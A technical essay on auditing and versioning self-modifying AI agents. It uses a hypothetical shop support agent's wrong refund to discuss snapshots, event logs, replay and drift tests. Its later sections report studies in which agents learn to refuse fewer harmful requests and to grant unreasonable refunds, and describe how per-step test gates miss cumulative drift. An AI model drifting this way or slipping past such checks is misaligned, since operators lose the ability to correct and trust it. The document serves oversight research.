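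Such a copy is inconsistent, because its parts could not all have existed together. This will not happen often. If the agent makes 50 linked edits of this kind a day, spread evenly, one will fall within a three-second gap in about 0.17% of snapshots, or once in 24 days at one snapshot an hour. But agents do not spread their edits evenly, so the risk is higher during busy, confused hours, which are the ones investigators will ask for.

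On a single machine the remedy is to freeze everything before copying anything. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, built a system that does this for agents that use tools:

1. It waits for commands in progress to finish and blocks new ones.
2. It freezes every program in the agent's sandbox.
3. It saves the programs with CRIU and takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the files.
4. It records how far the agent had got in its sequence of calls to outside services.
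5. It unfreezes the sandbox, and marks the snapshot as valid only if every part succeeded.

This added 1% to 3% to the time agents needed for system and database administration. The weak point is the outside services, which the operator cannot freeze. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody except the agent changes the data it sees there. That assumption fails in a shop, where customers and staff change orders all day. The shop's snapshot cannot contain the order system as it stood on day 40, so somebody has to save the order system's responses to the agent.

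### Two agents and one message

When agents run on several machines, no single command can freeze them all at the same instant, because the machines' clocks never agree exactly. Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) showed how to take a consistent snapshot without using a shared clock or stopping anything.

Say the support agent sends a separate payment agent one message: "pay €40". If somebody copies the support agent just before it sends the message, and the payment agent just after it receives it, the copies contain a request that arrived without anyone having sent it. To prevent this, the agents pass each other a marker, a special message that has no effect on their work. Three rules govern it:

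- An agent that records its own state sends a marker on every outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
- An agent that receives a marker and has not yet recorded its state does so at once, and records that channel as empty.
- An agent that receives a marker after recording its state saves the messages that reached it on that channel in between. Those messages were in transit.

Here is how the rules work if the payment agent starts a snapshot while the request is on its way:

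1. The payment agent records its state, which contains no request, and sends a marker to the support agent.
2. The request arrives. The payment agent deals with it as usual and also keeps a copy for the snapshot, because it has not yet had a marker from the support agent.
3. The support agent receives the marker. It records its state, in which it has sent the request, records the channel from the payment agent as empty and sends a marker back.
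4. The payment agent receives that marker and closes its record of the channel, which contains one message: "pay €40".

In the assembled snapshot, the support agent has sent a request that the payment agent has not yet received, and the request is saved as a message in transit. If the support agent instead starts the snapshot just before it sends the request, its marker travels ahead of the request, so the payment agent records its state before reading the request. Neither agent's recorded state includes the request, and the snapshot is again consistent.

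Let n be the number of messages sent on a channel before the sender recorded its state, and m the number received before the receiver recorded its own. The rules are based on the condition that a consistent snapshot needs n ≥ m and the saved channel must contain exactly messages m + 1 to n. In the numbered example, n = 1 and m = 0. In the faulty copy, n = 0 and m = 1, so the copy shows a message as received but not yet sent.

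Chandy and Lamport assume that channels deliver every message intact, in the order sent and after a finite delay, and that agents share no memory. For the snapshot to finish, every agent must either start one or be reachable, through some chain of channels, from an agent that did. Some modern agents break these assumptions. A message queue that retries failed deliveries may change the order. Two agents that read and write the same store of notes can influence each other without sending a message, so the shop would have to treat the store as a third participant with its own state and markers. A rented service will not pass markers on.

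The snapshot may also show a state the system was never in. In the original paper's example, which is worked through in slides from the University of Waterloo, the recorded state differs from all four states the system passed through. The system could still have reached the recorded state from its starting state, and gone on from there to its final state. That is good enough for detecting conditions that persist once they arise, which was the algorithm's purpose. An agent having learned and kept a bad skill is one such condition. But if a refund was caused by a wrong note that existed for two minutes, the snapshot may miss the note, and an investigator would do better with a true freeze.

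### What it costs to store

Copying all 142.4 GB every hour would take up about 3.4 TB a day. By day 46, the copies would total 157 TB, nearly all of it the same base weights stored 1,104 times.

Storing each part once, under its hash, and having each snapshot's manifest refer to it takes far less space. The base weights then take up a fixed 140 GB, and each night's adapter adds 0.4 GB. If 2% of the notes change every hour, they add 40 MB an hour, or about 1 GB a day. By day 46 the archive holds a little over 200 GB and can still reproduce the agent as it was at any hour. The saving depends on the base weights not changing. A company that retrained a model of this size every five hours, as Cursor does with its own model, would add about 670 GB a day.

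Storing only changes makes later snapshots depend on earlier ones. If a clean-up job deletes the notes from day 1 because of their age, it may ruin every snapshot up to day 46. Guo and colleagues' system limits how far this damage spreads by making a fresh full copy of the program's RAM after a set number of partial ones. Dong and colleagues delete a partial copy only when no snapshot still in use depends on it.

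### Isolating the copy

A copy of the support agent is a working agent with the same passwords as the live one, and it may be halfway through a refund. Before anyone starts the copy, the shop has to make sure it can't make payments, send emails or log in to anything.

A copy of a running system can contain passwords in memory as well as in files. Kubernetes' *Forensic container analysis* (2023) demonstrates the method on a small test program with a secret key in its RAM, placed there before the checkpoint for the analyst to look for. Deleting a credentials file from the copy would not remove such a key. It is safer to give the live agent new credentials and cancel the old ones, so that any left in the copy are useless. Investigators can replace the old credentials in the copy with dummy ones, because an agent that finds none may behave differently.

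Permissions need more care. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents that modify themselves, gives a copy less authority than the original. It also discards the language-model actions that were waiting to run and removes expired or revoked permissions. These are sensible protections, but they may remove what an investigator is looking for. If staff raised the agent's refund limit on day 38, a copy with a lower limit might not attempt the refund. The shop should leave the agent's own record of its permissions unchanged and enforce the restrictions outside the agent, where its tool calls arrive.

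That boundary is also the place to replace the tools. *ACRFence* (2026), a safeguard for restored agents, logs every irreversible call an agent makes. A language model then compares each call from a restored agent with the log. If the call means the same as the original, the agent gets the recorded response and nothing happens in the outside world. If it differs in substance, such as paying a different recipient, the safeguard blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch. The safeguard also warns the agent before the agent reuses a single-use credential.

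The shop could use recorded responses as long as the copy does what the original did. Once the copy tries to refund €60 where the original refunded €40, no recorded response fits, and a simulated payment service has to respond instead. A language model that judges whether two calls match will sometimes be wrong, so it should never be the only barrier between the copy and a bank, and the shop should also close the network. The shop has its own base weights, so it can run the model inside the closed network. An operator that rents its model must leave one route open to the provider, but it can send all traffic through a single program that blocks every other destination.

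Another problem is that copies of one snapshot all start with identical contents in RAM. If those contents include the starting value of the random-number generator, 149 copies may give the same reply 149 times. The investigators would then have only one try, and would probably miss a fault that appears in 2% of runs. Each copy therefore needs fresh randomness before its test begins. AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises developers on how to keep machines distinct when they start from the same snapshot.

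### Snapshots taken after the alarm

A first snapshot taken on day 46 does not capture the agent as it was on day 40, and neither does a late hold. Even an alarm that goes off within a minute may be too late, because the agent may already have written a note that the customer was pleased. That note will affect how the copy treats the next request, and an investigator cannot correct for it without knowing it is there.

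Routine snapshots get closer to the moment of the refund. A 2026 talk at FOSDEM, a conference on open-source software, recommended automating them and keeping fuller audit logs. With hourly snapshots, the last one before the refund is 30 minutes old on average. The agent handles about 83 conversations an hour, so about 42 take place between that snapshot and the refund. If one conversation in 200 leaves a note that would affect the decision, the snapshot lacks something relevant about 19% of the time. Snapshots every five minutes cut this to under 2%. If the agent had to stop for a second each time, the pauses would add up to nearly five minutes a day. Copy-on-write would eliminate almost all of that.

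The shop could also take a snapshot just before every refund. That would preserve the state needed to investigate wrong refunds, but not faults that nobody anticipated. Given DeltaBox's ten milliseconds, a snapshot before every action seems feasible for one agent in one sandbox. But the support agent holds many conversations at once and shares its notes among them, so a snapshot between two actions in one conversation may fall in the middle of an action in another. More frequent snapshots shorten the gaps between them, but the shop still needs a record of what happened after the last snapshot so that investigators can rebuild the states in between.

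## The case for logging every change

A snapshot preserves the agent only as it was when somebody chose to copy it. If the shop also records every change to the agent, in order, it can rebuild the agent as it was at any moment. In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) goes further and treats the event log as the authoritative record, to be trusted over the agent's notes and skill files if they disagree. On this view, those files are only the current result of applying the log, much as a bank balance is the result of past deposits and withdrawals.

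A log can also explain a change. A copy from day 40 might contain the note "refund late parcels without asking" but not show where it came from. An investigator can use the log to find the conversation in which the agent wrote it.

### Rebuilding day 40

Programmers call this method event sourcing. It starts from a snapshot s₀, applies each recorded change eₖ in order, and stops at the chosen moment:

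sₖ = apply(sₖ₋₁, eₖ)

The apply step resembles the update rule U, but U uses a language model to generate the agent's notes, and the model's output may differ the next time it runs. The apply step only repeats what the agent wrote at the time, so it gives the same result on every run. The log must therefore contain outcomes. An entry that reads "the agent summarised the conversation" is useless for rebuilding, because a second summary would use different words, so the entry has to contain the summary itself.

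Say the shop takes one snapshot each morning at 08:00, and the agent makes the wrong refund at 11:42 on day 40. About 300 conversations take place in between, and they produce some 3,000 events. Most have nothing to do with the refund, but these do:

| Event since 08:00 | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1,041 | 09:15 | The agent notes that the courier is running two days late |
| 3,055 | 11:40 | A customer asking about parcel 5521 types 5512 by mistake, and the agent notes that parcel 5512 is lost |
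| 3,079 | 11:42 | The customer who received parcel 5512 writes in about it |
| 3,083 | 11:42 | The agent refunds her €40 |
| 3,097 | 11:43 | The customer with parcel 5521 corrects the number, and the agent corrects its note |

The investigators load the snapshot and apply every change up to event 3,082. The rebuilt agent has the wrong note about parcel 5512. It also has the skill from day 31, which was in the snapshot and includes an instruction to refund lost parcels without checking.

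The wrong note existed for three minutes. Hourly snapshots at 11:00 and noon would have missed it, and anyone with only those snapshots would probably have blamed the skill alone.

### What an entry must hold

A useful log entry has to hold more than a programmer would normally save for debugging, because auditors and investigators will use it to answer questions that nobody has asked yet.

| Field | Question it answers |
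|---|---|
| Exact model version that the provider returned | Which weights wrote this reply? |
| Full text sent to the model | What had the agent read when it decided? |
| Sampling settings | How much did chance affect the reply? |
| Retrieved documents and notes, with their versions | Which information did the search find, and which did it miss? |
| Tool calls and their results | What did the agent do, and what came back? |
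| Changes of state, with the new content | What was different for the next customer? |
| Sequence number and time | What had already happened by then? |
| Parent event | What prompted this? |

A model's name in the log may not identify the version that ran, because many providers let customers request a model by an alias, a general name that can later point to a newer version. Nakajima prints an abridged sample entry that lists the model as "claude-sonnet-4-5", with no version date. The support agent runs on the shop's own weights, so its log should include the hashes of the base weights and that night's adapter.

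The full text sent to the model is also hard to capture, because the harness may add to it at the last moment. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime built at Amazon for agents that write their own tools. The runtime assembles the system prompt when the agent starts and saves it as the first record in the log. Each request then gets a few extra notes suited to the model receiving it, which are not logged. The team acknowledges that nobody can reproduce a request exactly from the log alone.

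A sequence number from a single writer reliably establishes the order of events, which timestamps from different machines do not. But the support agent holds many conversations at once, so neighbouring entries are often unrelated. The parent event links each entry to the one that led to it. An investigator can trace the refund back to the model's reply, then to the request, the retrieved note and finally the message with the mistyped number.

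A conversation transcript would not be enough for an audit or incident investigation. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes an agent that appears to send the same payment instruction twice. The transcript contains two messages but usually doesn't show whether the payment service acted on one or both. Jarmak recommends separate log entries for sending the call, receiving the reply and saving the result. The argument is persuasive, though Jarmak cites no controlled study comparing such logs with plain transcripts.

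Storage is not much of an obstacle. If each conversation takes five model calls and each call sends 80 KB of text, 2,000 conversations produce 800 MB a day, or about 37 GB by day 46. Much of that is repeated instructions, which the shop can store once. But the log contains everything customers wrote, so the shop cannot simply keep it forever.

### Why the record has to come first

Few researchers work on audit or rollback. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that 269 touch on retrieving stored information and 200 on writing it. Only 88 touch on audit, which they define as reconstructing which records led to a given action, and 27 on rollback. These counts include any work that deals with the subject at all, so fewer than 88 will have tested an audit.

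The survey also explains why audit tools cannot be added later. An audit depends on provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from, and the agent has to save that record when it writes the information. If the agent condenses ten notes into one summary and drops their sources, the investigators on day 46 can still read the summary but cannot tell which customer's conversation the mistake came from.

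The same dependence makes a log hard to shorten safely. If the shop deletes old entries to save space or protect privacy, it may delete the record of how the agent acquired a skill it still uses.

### Replaying recorded responses

Rebuilding the agent's files shows what it could have read. Replay goes further by running the episode again. Nakajima's system, ActiveGraph, does this using recorded responses instead of calling a language model.

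ActiveGraph turns its log into a graph of objects and the links between them, such as a claim and the document that supports it. Small programs called behaviours run whenever a relevant part of the graph changes. Some of them call a language model, and the system logs each reply under a hash of the whole request, which covers the instructions, messages, model name and tool descriptions. When a behaviour makes an identical request during replay, it gets the recorded reply.

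There are two modes:

- In permissive replay, the system takes events from the log and uses recorded replies wherever the hashes match. If somebody has edited a prompt, the hash no longer matches, so the system calls the model again and adds the fresh reply to a new run.
- In strict replay, the behaviours run again and the system compares each new event with the recorded one. It stops at the first difference.

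A behaviour that reads the computer's clock fails strict replay because the time has changed, but it passes permissive replay. Strict replay is better for investigations because it tests whether the log accounts for everything the software did, whereas permissive replay can mix old replies with new ones.

The shop would also have to match replies by their place in the sequence, because two customers who open with "where is my parcel?" may produce identical requests and get different answers. The shop could not use the hash to distinguish those answers.

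In Nakajima's demonstration, the system researched three sample companies as possible investments. It produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and the logs from two runs matched byte for byte. This is good evidence that the bookkeeping works, but every reply came from a file prepared in advance, so the demonstration did not test recording from a live model.

The agent in it also did not modify itself. Nakajima argues that a change to an agent's rules would be an event like any other, which people could replay, undo or compare with an alternative, but says that the work does not evaluate this. The design also leaves open how several agents should write to one log at the same time, and it replays every event from the beginning, even if there are a million. The shop's log would reach about 800,000 events by day 40, so the morning snapshot saves a lot of replaying.

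*ESAA* (2026) applies event sourcing to two software projects, the larger of which had four agents working at once. In both, replaying the logged events rebuilt the project's state, and a hash confirmed the result. The logs held 49 and 86 events, fewer than the support agent produces in 15 minutes.

### A history in Git

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes the best example of a log from an agent in daily use. The agent served one operator over 23 days and ran on 19 of them. It kept its facts, past cases, tasks, emails and other records in ten stores that it could add to but not overwrite, and it worked out its current state by replaying them. A backup program also saved the agent's whole folder to Git, a version-control system, every five minutes by default. An operator can restore the folder from any save, or compare two saves to see which facts the agent added between them.

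Brady demonstrates an audit on one episode, from 11:05:14 on March 28. A separate program read the logs without access to the running agent. According to the logs, the safety check scored the request 0.00 and let it through, and the harness classified it as complex and sent it to Claude Opus 4.6. Over the next 56 seconds, the agent made six model calls and five tool calls, two of which wrote to its memory. A similar account of 11:42 on day 40 would help the shop's investigators. The logs for the full 23 days took up only 41.3 MB.

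As Brady says, the evidence is limited to one agent, one operator, and episodes chosen as illustrations, with no rigorous check of their accuracy. Brady also leaves a discrepancy unexplained, identifying the audited episode as the one in which the agent diagnosed a fault in its own infrastructure but elsewhere dating that diagnosis to March 15.

More important for pinning, the audit read the logs and did not restore anything. Brady writes that an old Git save and the session-resume function together allow exact reconstruction of a past session. Two features of the design make that doubtful. The model belongs to another company, so Git has no copy of it. And the agent trusts a fact less as the fact ages, by a formula it applies at the moment of reading:

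c(t) = c₀ · 2^(−t/30)

Here c₀ is the original confidence and t is the fact's age in days. A fact with a confidence of 0.80 on day 40 drops to 0.70 by day 46, although nothing in the file has changed. Investigators who restore the files without also setting back the clock will get an agent that is less confident than the one that acted.

### Changes that never reach the log

A log records only the changes that pass through it. If an engineer repairs a skill file directly on the server, the log won't include the repair, and every later state rebuilt from the log will be wrong without any warning.

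The shop can detect this with its snapshots. It starts from Tuesday's, applies a day of events and compares the hash of the result with Wednesday's. A mismatch means that something changed outside the log in those 24 hours. The log therefore needs snapshots both as starting points and as a check. (The comparison catches accidents. Someone who can alter both the log and the snapshots is a different problem.)

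Crashes cause another kind of gap, because paying a customer and recording the payment are separate operations and the program may stop between them. L3M logs each action before taking it, so a crash leaves an entry without a result. That is better than a payment without an entry, but someone still has to check with the payment service whether the payment went through.

Jarmak compared two versions of a program that merges code changes. The simple version, killed after it had requested a merge but before it had recorded the result, requested the merge again on restart and reported success. The other version, which recorded the planned merge before requesting it, made only one request, then stopped and called for a human. Log entries held in memory and written to disk in batches don't give this protection, because a crash erases the entries that would explain it.

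Old logs also need software that can read them. Jarmak advises saving with each snapshot the number of the last event it includes and the software versions that can load it. Jarmak also advises refusing to load a snapshot that the current software cannot interpret. Otherwise, a program that loads half of day 40's state will still answer questions about refunds, and its answers will look normal.

### One recorded answer

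Recorded responses can settle some questions more firmly than any amount of testing on a copy could. For example, if the text sent to the model at 11:42 did not include the note about parcel 5512, the model cannot have relied on that note for its reply.

But a replay with recorded responses will always end in the refund, because the recording includes the reply that ordered it. The replay doesn't run the model, so the result would be the same even if the shop had deleted the model. A successful strict replay is therefore evidence only about the software around the model.

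The investigators most want to know whether the agent would have paid without the note. Removing the note changes the request, and the log holds no reply to the changed request. They also can't use the log to determine how likely the refund was, because it holds only one draw from π(a | s₄₀, x), which looks the same whether the agent would have made this refund 2% of the time or 90%.

To go further, they have to run the model again for fresh responses. That requires the pinned weights, and the rebuilt agent may not behave as the original did. The log still reduces how much they have to rerun. Jarmak describes replaying from a changed step by keeping everything before it, rerunning only what depends on it, and saving the result as a new branch so that the original record survives. For the shop, this would mean removing event 3,055, following the parent links to the conversations that used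 the note, and rerunning only those.

### Rebuilding weights from a training log

Event sourcing works well for notes and skill files because their new content is short text. In principle, the shop could treat its adapter the same way by logging each night's training conversations and rerunning the training when someone needs an old version, but this is hard in practice.

Computers round most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts and may combine them in a different order each time, and another model of GPU splits the sum differently. Training repeats such sums many times, and each result affects the next step.

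Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, does not solve this. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) found that image-recognition models still differed after training from the same initial values on the same data in the same order. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), a shared seed did not guarantee the same random numbers, because the software generated large batches of them in parallel. The researchers had to generate them in batches of at most 40,960 numbers. With that and other controls, they reproduced training runs between every pair of three GPU types.

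According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful settings can make training repeatable on a given platform and software release, but generally not across different GPU designs or software versions. To repeat a training run exactly, the shop would therefore have to keep its old hardware and software as well as its data.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) show what it takes to remove that restriction. At the company Gensyn, they trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any training step, bit for bit, on an ordinary GPU or even a CPU. They had to fix the order of every sum inside the GPUs, the order of the training data, and the order in which the machines combined their results. Each random number had to depend only on the seed and its position in the sequence. Their arithmetic software, which *Verde* (2025) also describes,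 imposes the same order of operations on every type of hardware.

The training ran on 48 H100 GPUs for almost 28 days, at about a fifth of the speed of a well-optimised conventional setup. Repeating the whole run on one machine is still infeasible. Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so that many people can each check a few steps.

For the shop, saving each finished adapter is far simpler than rebuilding it. All the versions up to day 46 take up about 18 GB, and loading one requires no training. A company that retrains a whole model every few hours has more reason to consider rebuilding, because its checkpoints are much larger. It could save every tenth version and recompute the others, but only if it had trained reproducibly from the start, which makes training slower. Most companies would spend less by buying enough disks to save every version.

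However, as Ding and colleagues point out, a change to weights carries no record of what caused it. Besides storing the weights, the shop should record which conversations went into each night's training. Investigators could learn from day 40's adapter that the agent had become too generous, but not which customers' conversations had made it so.

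## The case for studying the sequence of changes

Holds, copies and logs help the shop examine one state, the support agent at 11:42 on day 40. But the fault may lie in the update rule U that produced that state. Suppose the nightly training job rewards customer satisfaction, and so rewards wrong refunds. The shop finds the over-generous adapter, seals it and restores the one from day 10. A month later the agent is over-generous again, because the same job has trained it on the same kind of reward.

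Each update may also look harmless. If each night's training raises the rate of wrong refunds by 0.05 percentage points, the rate climbs from 0.1% to 2% in 38 nights. An engineer who sends 3,000 test messages to Monday's agent and to Tuesday's should expect one or two more wrong refunds from Tuesday's, a difference that could easily be chance. The same test would produce about 3 wrong refunds from the first version and 60 from the last.

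For reasons like these, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, analyses the change from one state to the next instead of the state itself. It notes that the information need not be harmful at first. In the shop, a note that one customer received a goodwill refund is true and useful, but if the agent turns it into a skill for all customers, it becomes an expensive policy that nobody approved.

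### Five layers, and a revert that fell short

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, calls this compositional drift: updates that are each reasonable add up to behaviour that nobody authorized. Tallam divides an agent into five layers and scores how hard each is to govern:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe it. All four run from 0 to 1. Tallam chose the values for illustration and did not measure them.

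| Layer | Nearest part of the shop's agent | Score g |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Base weights | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment, which shapes defaults and refusals | Base weights | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative, the agent's written description of itself | Instructions | 0.02 |
| Memory | Notes | 0.61 |
| Weight-level adaptation | Adapter | 0.90 |

Instructions score low because anyone can read them and put the old text back. But an agent following new instructions also stores different notes, and those notes remain after somebody restores the old instructions. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem and ran a small experiment to look for it.

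The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Its original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version called for brief, decisive ones. During a training phase under the edited version, users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent selected what to remember. Tallam then gave the agent five ambiguous tasks, such as deciding with incomplete data whether to install a security patch. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers.

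| Condition | Self-description | Memory from training | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | No | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | No | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The hysteresis ratio is the share of the drift that remains after a revert. If D measures the difference between two states and R restores some layers of the later state, then, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero:

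H = D(s₀, R(s₁)) / D(s₀, s₁)

With the score for decisive style as a proxy for D, the ratio is (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. About two-thirds of the change remained after Tallam restored the original self-description.

This is a very small test. Tallam does not say how many times each task ran. Every average is a multiple of 0.2, as five whole-number scores would give, so the result may rest on 20 answers. If one of the five reverted answers had scored two points lower, the ratio would have been 0.60. The experiment also lacks an agent that kept its original self-description and met the same impatient users. That agent might have become decisive too, because its notes recorded that users wanted quick answers.

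Tallam followed this with a pilot of 240 answers from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing the judge with measures of how much each answer's text differed from the control's. When the measure compared meaning, the ratios were 0.78 and 0.80, though Tallam warns against comparing them directly with 0.68. The memory in this pilot was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that the agent had not written. No condition both restored the self-description and cleared the memory, so, as Tallam acknowledges, the pilot cannot separate lasting drift from the effect of adding any text to the prompt.

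The two experiments do support the narrow point that restoring the most readable part of an agent may not restore its behaviour. The shop would face the same problem if it restored the skills from day 30 but kept the memory from day 46. Neither experiment changed any weights, so they provide no evidence about adapters.

### Evidence that learning can weaken safety

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, provided early evidence that agents can become less safe through ordinary learning. They tested changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow, and found problems in all four:

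- Models that trained on data they had generated themselves became less safe on every benchmark the researchers tried.
- A coding agent spent three rounds summarising lessons from its own bug-fixing work. With those lessons in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%.
- Agents that built a tool for one task and reused it in a more sensitive one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, averaged over eight models.
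- An automated search for a better coding workflow cut refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%.

The timing differed too. When the researchers tested self-training models every ten steps over 200 steps, safety declined gradually. A simulated customer-service agent that learned through memory stayed stable for 50 rounds, then became much less safe by round 60. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between those rounds and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. An auditor who examined it at round 50 would have found little wrong. The researchers used only ten test questions at each point, so the drop may have been less sharp than it looks.

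Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, and to decide for itself, raised refusals only to 66.9%.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only. Unsafe behaviour rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On one set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. The researchers also ran the kind of control that Tallam's pilot lacked, replacing the experience with extra instructions of the same length. In a version of the experiment where the agents kept learning, GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the experience and 38% with the instructions, so the increase came from the content of the memories rather than the longer prompt.

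Most of those memories described how to complete a task, and few described when to refuse. Retrieving more of them at once made the agent less safe, even though each was harmless by itself. This result is better evidence for compositional drift than Tallam's own experiment.

Skill files can also carry harm. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, ran 21 combinations of agents and learning methods through 525 tasks, in which malicious requests alternated with harmless ones. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in a new session with only harmless requests. The researchers cleared everything except the skill library between tasks and saved the library at every step, so they could trace later harm to a particular skill. An attacker supplied the malicious tasks, unlike in the main tests by Zhao and colleagues.

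These studies all found that learning can make an agent less safe, but they used benchmarks and simulated users, and newer models have since surpassed most of the ones they tested. They do not show how often learning has this effect in products whose operators test each update.

### Comparing versions on a fixed test set

An operator can detect drift by running a fixed set of test cases on successive versions. Comparing each version only with the one before can miss drift, as *HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, demonstrates. In this system, one AI agent rewrites another's harness, and a gate rejects any edit after which a previously solved task fails. Each task gets two tries and counts as solved if either succeeds. If an edit lowers the chance of success per try from 90% to 70%, the task's pass rate falls only from 99% to 91%, so the gate will usually miss the damage.

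As such losses added up, accuracy on 103 general-assistant tasks fell from a peak of 73.8% in the fourth round to 49.5% by the fifteenth. In a separate test on telecom customer service, five successive edits each added a "reminder" rule. A sixth reminder conflicted with the earlier ones, and compliance dropped from 94.7% to 80.7%.

The remedy is to limit cumulative change as well as change per step. If m(vₖ) is the failure rate of version k on the test set, both of these must hold:

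m(vₖ) − m(vₖ₋₁) ≤ δ

m(vₖ) − m(v₀) ≤ Δ

With only the first limit, n updates can raise the failure rate by nδ. If the shop sets δ at 0.1 percentage points, its nightly drift of 0.05 points passes every time. Setting Δ at 0.5 points stops the drift after about ten nights, when 3,000 test messages produce around 18 wrong refunds instead of 3. The reference version v₀ has to stay the same, because if the shop replaces it with each newly approved version, the second limit restricts only individual updates, as the first does.

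*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a stricter guard that reruns the whole test set under all current rules. The test fails if any case gets worse by a set amount, even if others improve. The guard can only detect faults that the test cases trigger and the metrics measure, and a noisy scorer will make it unreliable.

An operator can also limit how much untested change builds up. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has made more than 1,000 lines of unchecked edits and cannot continue until a security scan passes. A line count would work less well for the shop, because a single line telling the agent to refund lost parcels without checking does more harm than 1,000 lines of reformatting.

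The more edits a system tests, the more likely it is to accept a worthless one. If each worthless edit has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of 100 independent ones will almost certainly pass. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) sets one error budget for the whole series of edits and gives each test a smaller share of it than the last. It is still unclear whether this limit on errors holds in practice, because the agent proposes its own edits and may find weaknesses in the test, and because each edit changes the conditions for judging the next.

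### Searching the lineage by halving

Once a comparison shows that a fault appeared somewhere between two versions, investigators can search the lineage, the chain of versions that led to the present agent. Suppose the lineage has 1,000 versions, the first sound and the last faulty. Investigators test version 500. If it is sound, the fault came later, so they test version 750 next; otherwise they test version 250. Each test halves the range, so about ten tests are enough (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Each tested version needs many runs, because a rare fault may not appear in a few, and one wrong verdict sends the search into the wrong half.

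Programmers have long searched code this way with a tool called git bisect. *Time Travel* (2025) adds a language model that reads the changed lines and judges whether the behaviour in question is good or bad. That could help with skill files, but an adapter has no readable lines, so investigators have to run it.

The method assumes that a fault persists once it appears. Suppose a fault is present in versions 200 to 300, disappears, and returns in version 900. A search that uses the newest version as the faulty end of the range tests 500, 750 and 875, finds them all sound, and ends at 900. If version 250 issued the wrong refund, the search has found a change that reintroduced the fault but did not cause that refund. Investigators should instead use the version that issued the refund as the faulty end of the range. The search can still mislead them if the fault came and went several times before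 the incident.

Halving also finds only part of the cause when a fault needs two changes together. Suppose the refund on day 40 required both the skill from day 31 and the mistaken note about parcel 5512. Every version before 11:40 handles the customer's message correctly, so the search identifies only the note. The shop corrects the note but leaves the skill in place, and the fault could recur the next time somebody wrongly reports a parcel as lost. To find the skill, investigators can add the mistaken note to every earlier version and search again, which takes them back to day 31. They can then test the skill alone, the note alone, both and neither.

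Halving cannot find the cause of gradual drift. It can find the night when wrong refunds passed 1%, but that night's training was no worse than any other's. In the telecom test, halving would have identified the sixth reminder, even though all the reminders together caused the trouble. The system recovered only after it replaced the conflicting reminders with a structural change.

### The versions must already be pinned

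All of these methods need old versions that still run. Halving tests only ten versions out of 1,000, but nobody knows beforehand which ten, so the shop has to pin them all. A thousand adapters would take 400 GB. If the shop kept every tenth version, seven tests would narrow the search to a gap of ten. The shop could rebuild the notes and skills within that gap from the event log, but not the missing adapters.

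Studying the sequence therefore supplements pinning but cannot replace it. It also determines what is worth pinning. With only the state from day 40, the shop could find out how often that version made wrong refunds, but not whether the rate was rising. An isolated copy is better than a hold for studying the sequence because the copy can keep learning.

Copies that keep learning could also help show whether repairs last once an agent starts adapting again, a question on which Chen and colleagues found little evidence. They note that proof of a repair has to cover every place where the fault could return, whereas one successful attack proves a weakness. The shop could repair a copy, let it train for ten nights on recorded conversations and run the test set again before trusting the repair on the live agent.

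### How long an audit finding lasts

When versions change daily, a finding about Thursday's agent may be out of date by Friday. As a rough model, suppose each update has a probability h of overturning the finding. After n updates, it still holds with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. If h is 1%, the finding has an 81% chance of still holding after three weeks of nightly updates, and a 50% chance after 69 updates. On a five-hour cycle like Composer's, 69 updates take about two weeks.

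The shop can estimate h by running the auditors' tests on its pinned versions and counting how often the result changed. Even if 40 updates never changed the result, h could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate half of all findings would fail within ten nights.

The model also assumes that all updates are equally risky, which the experiments contradict. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, unsafe behaviour rose sharply in the early steps and then stayed high, so an audit done before an agent starts learning may go out of date soonest. By contrast, the customer-service agent studied by Shao and colleagues gave good results for 50 rounds before it changed.

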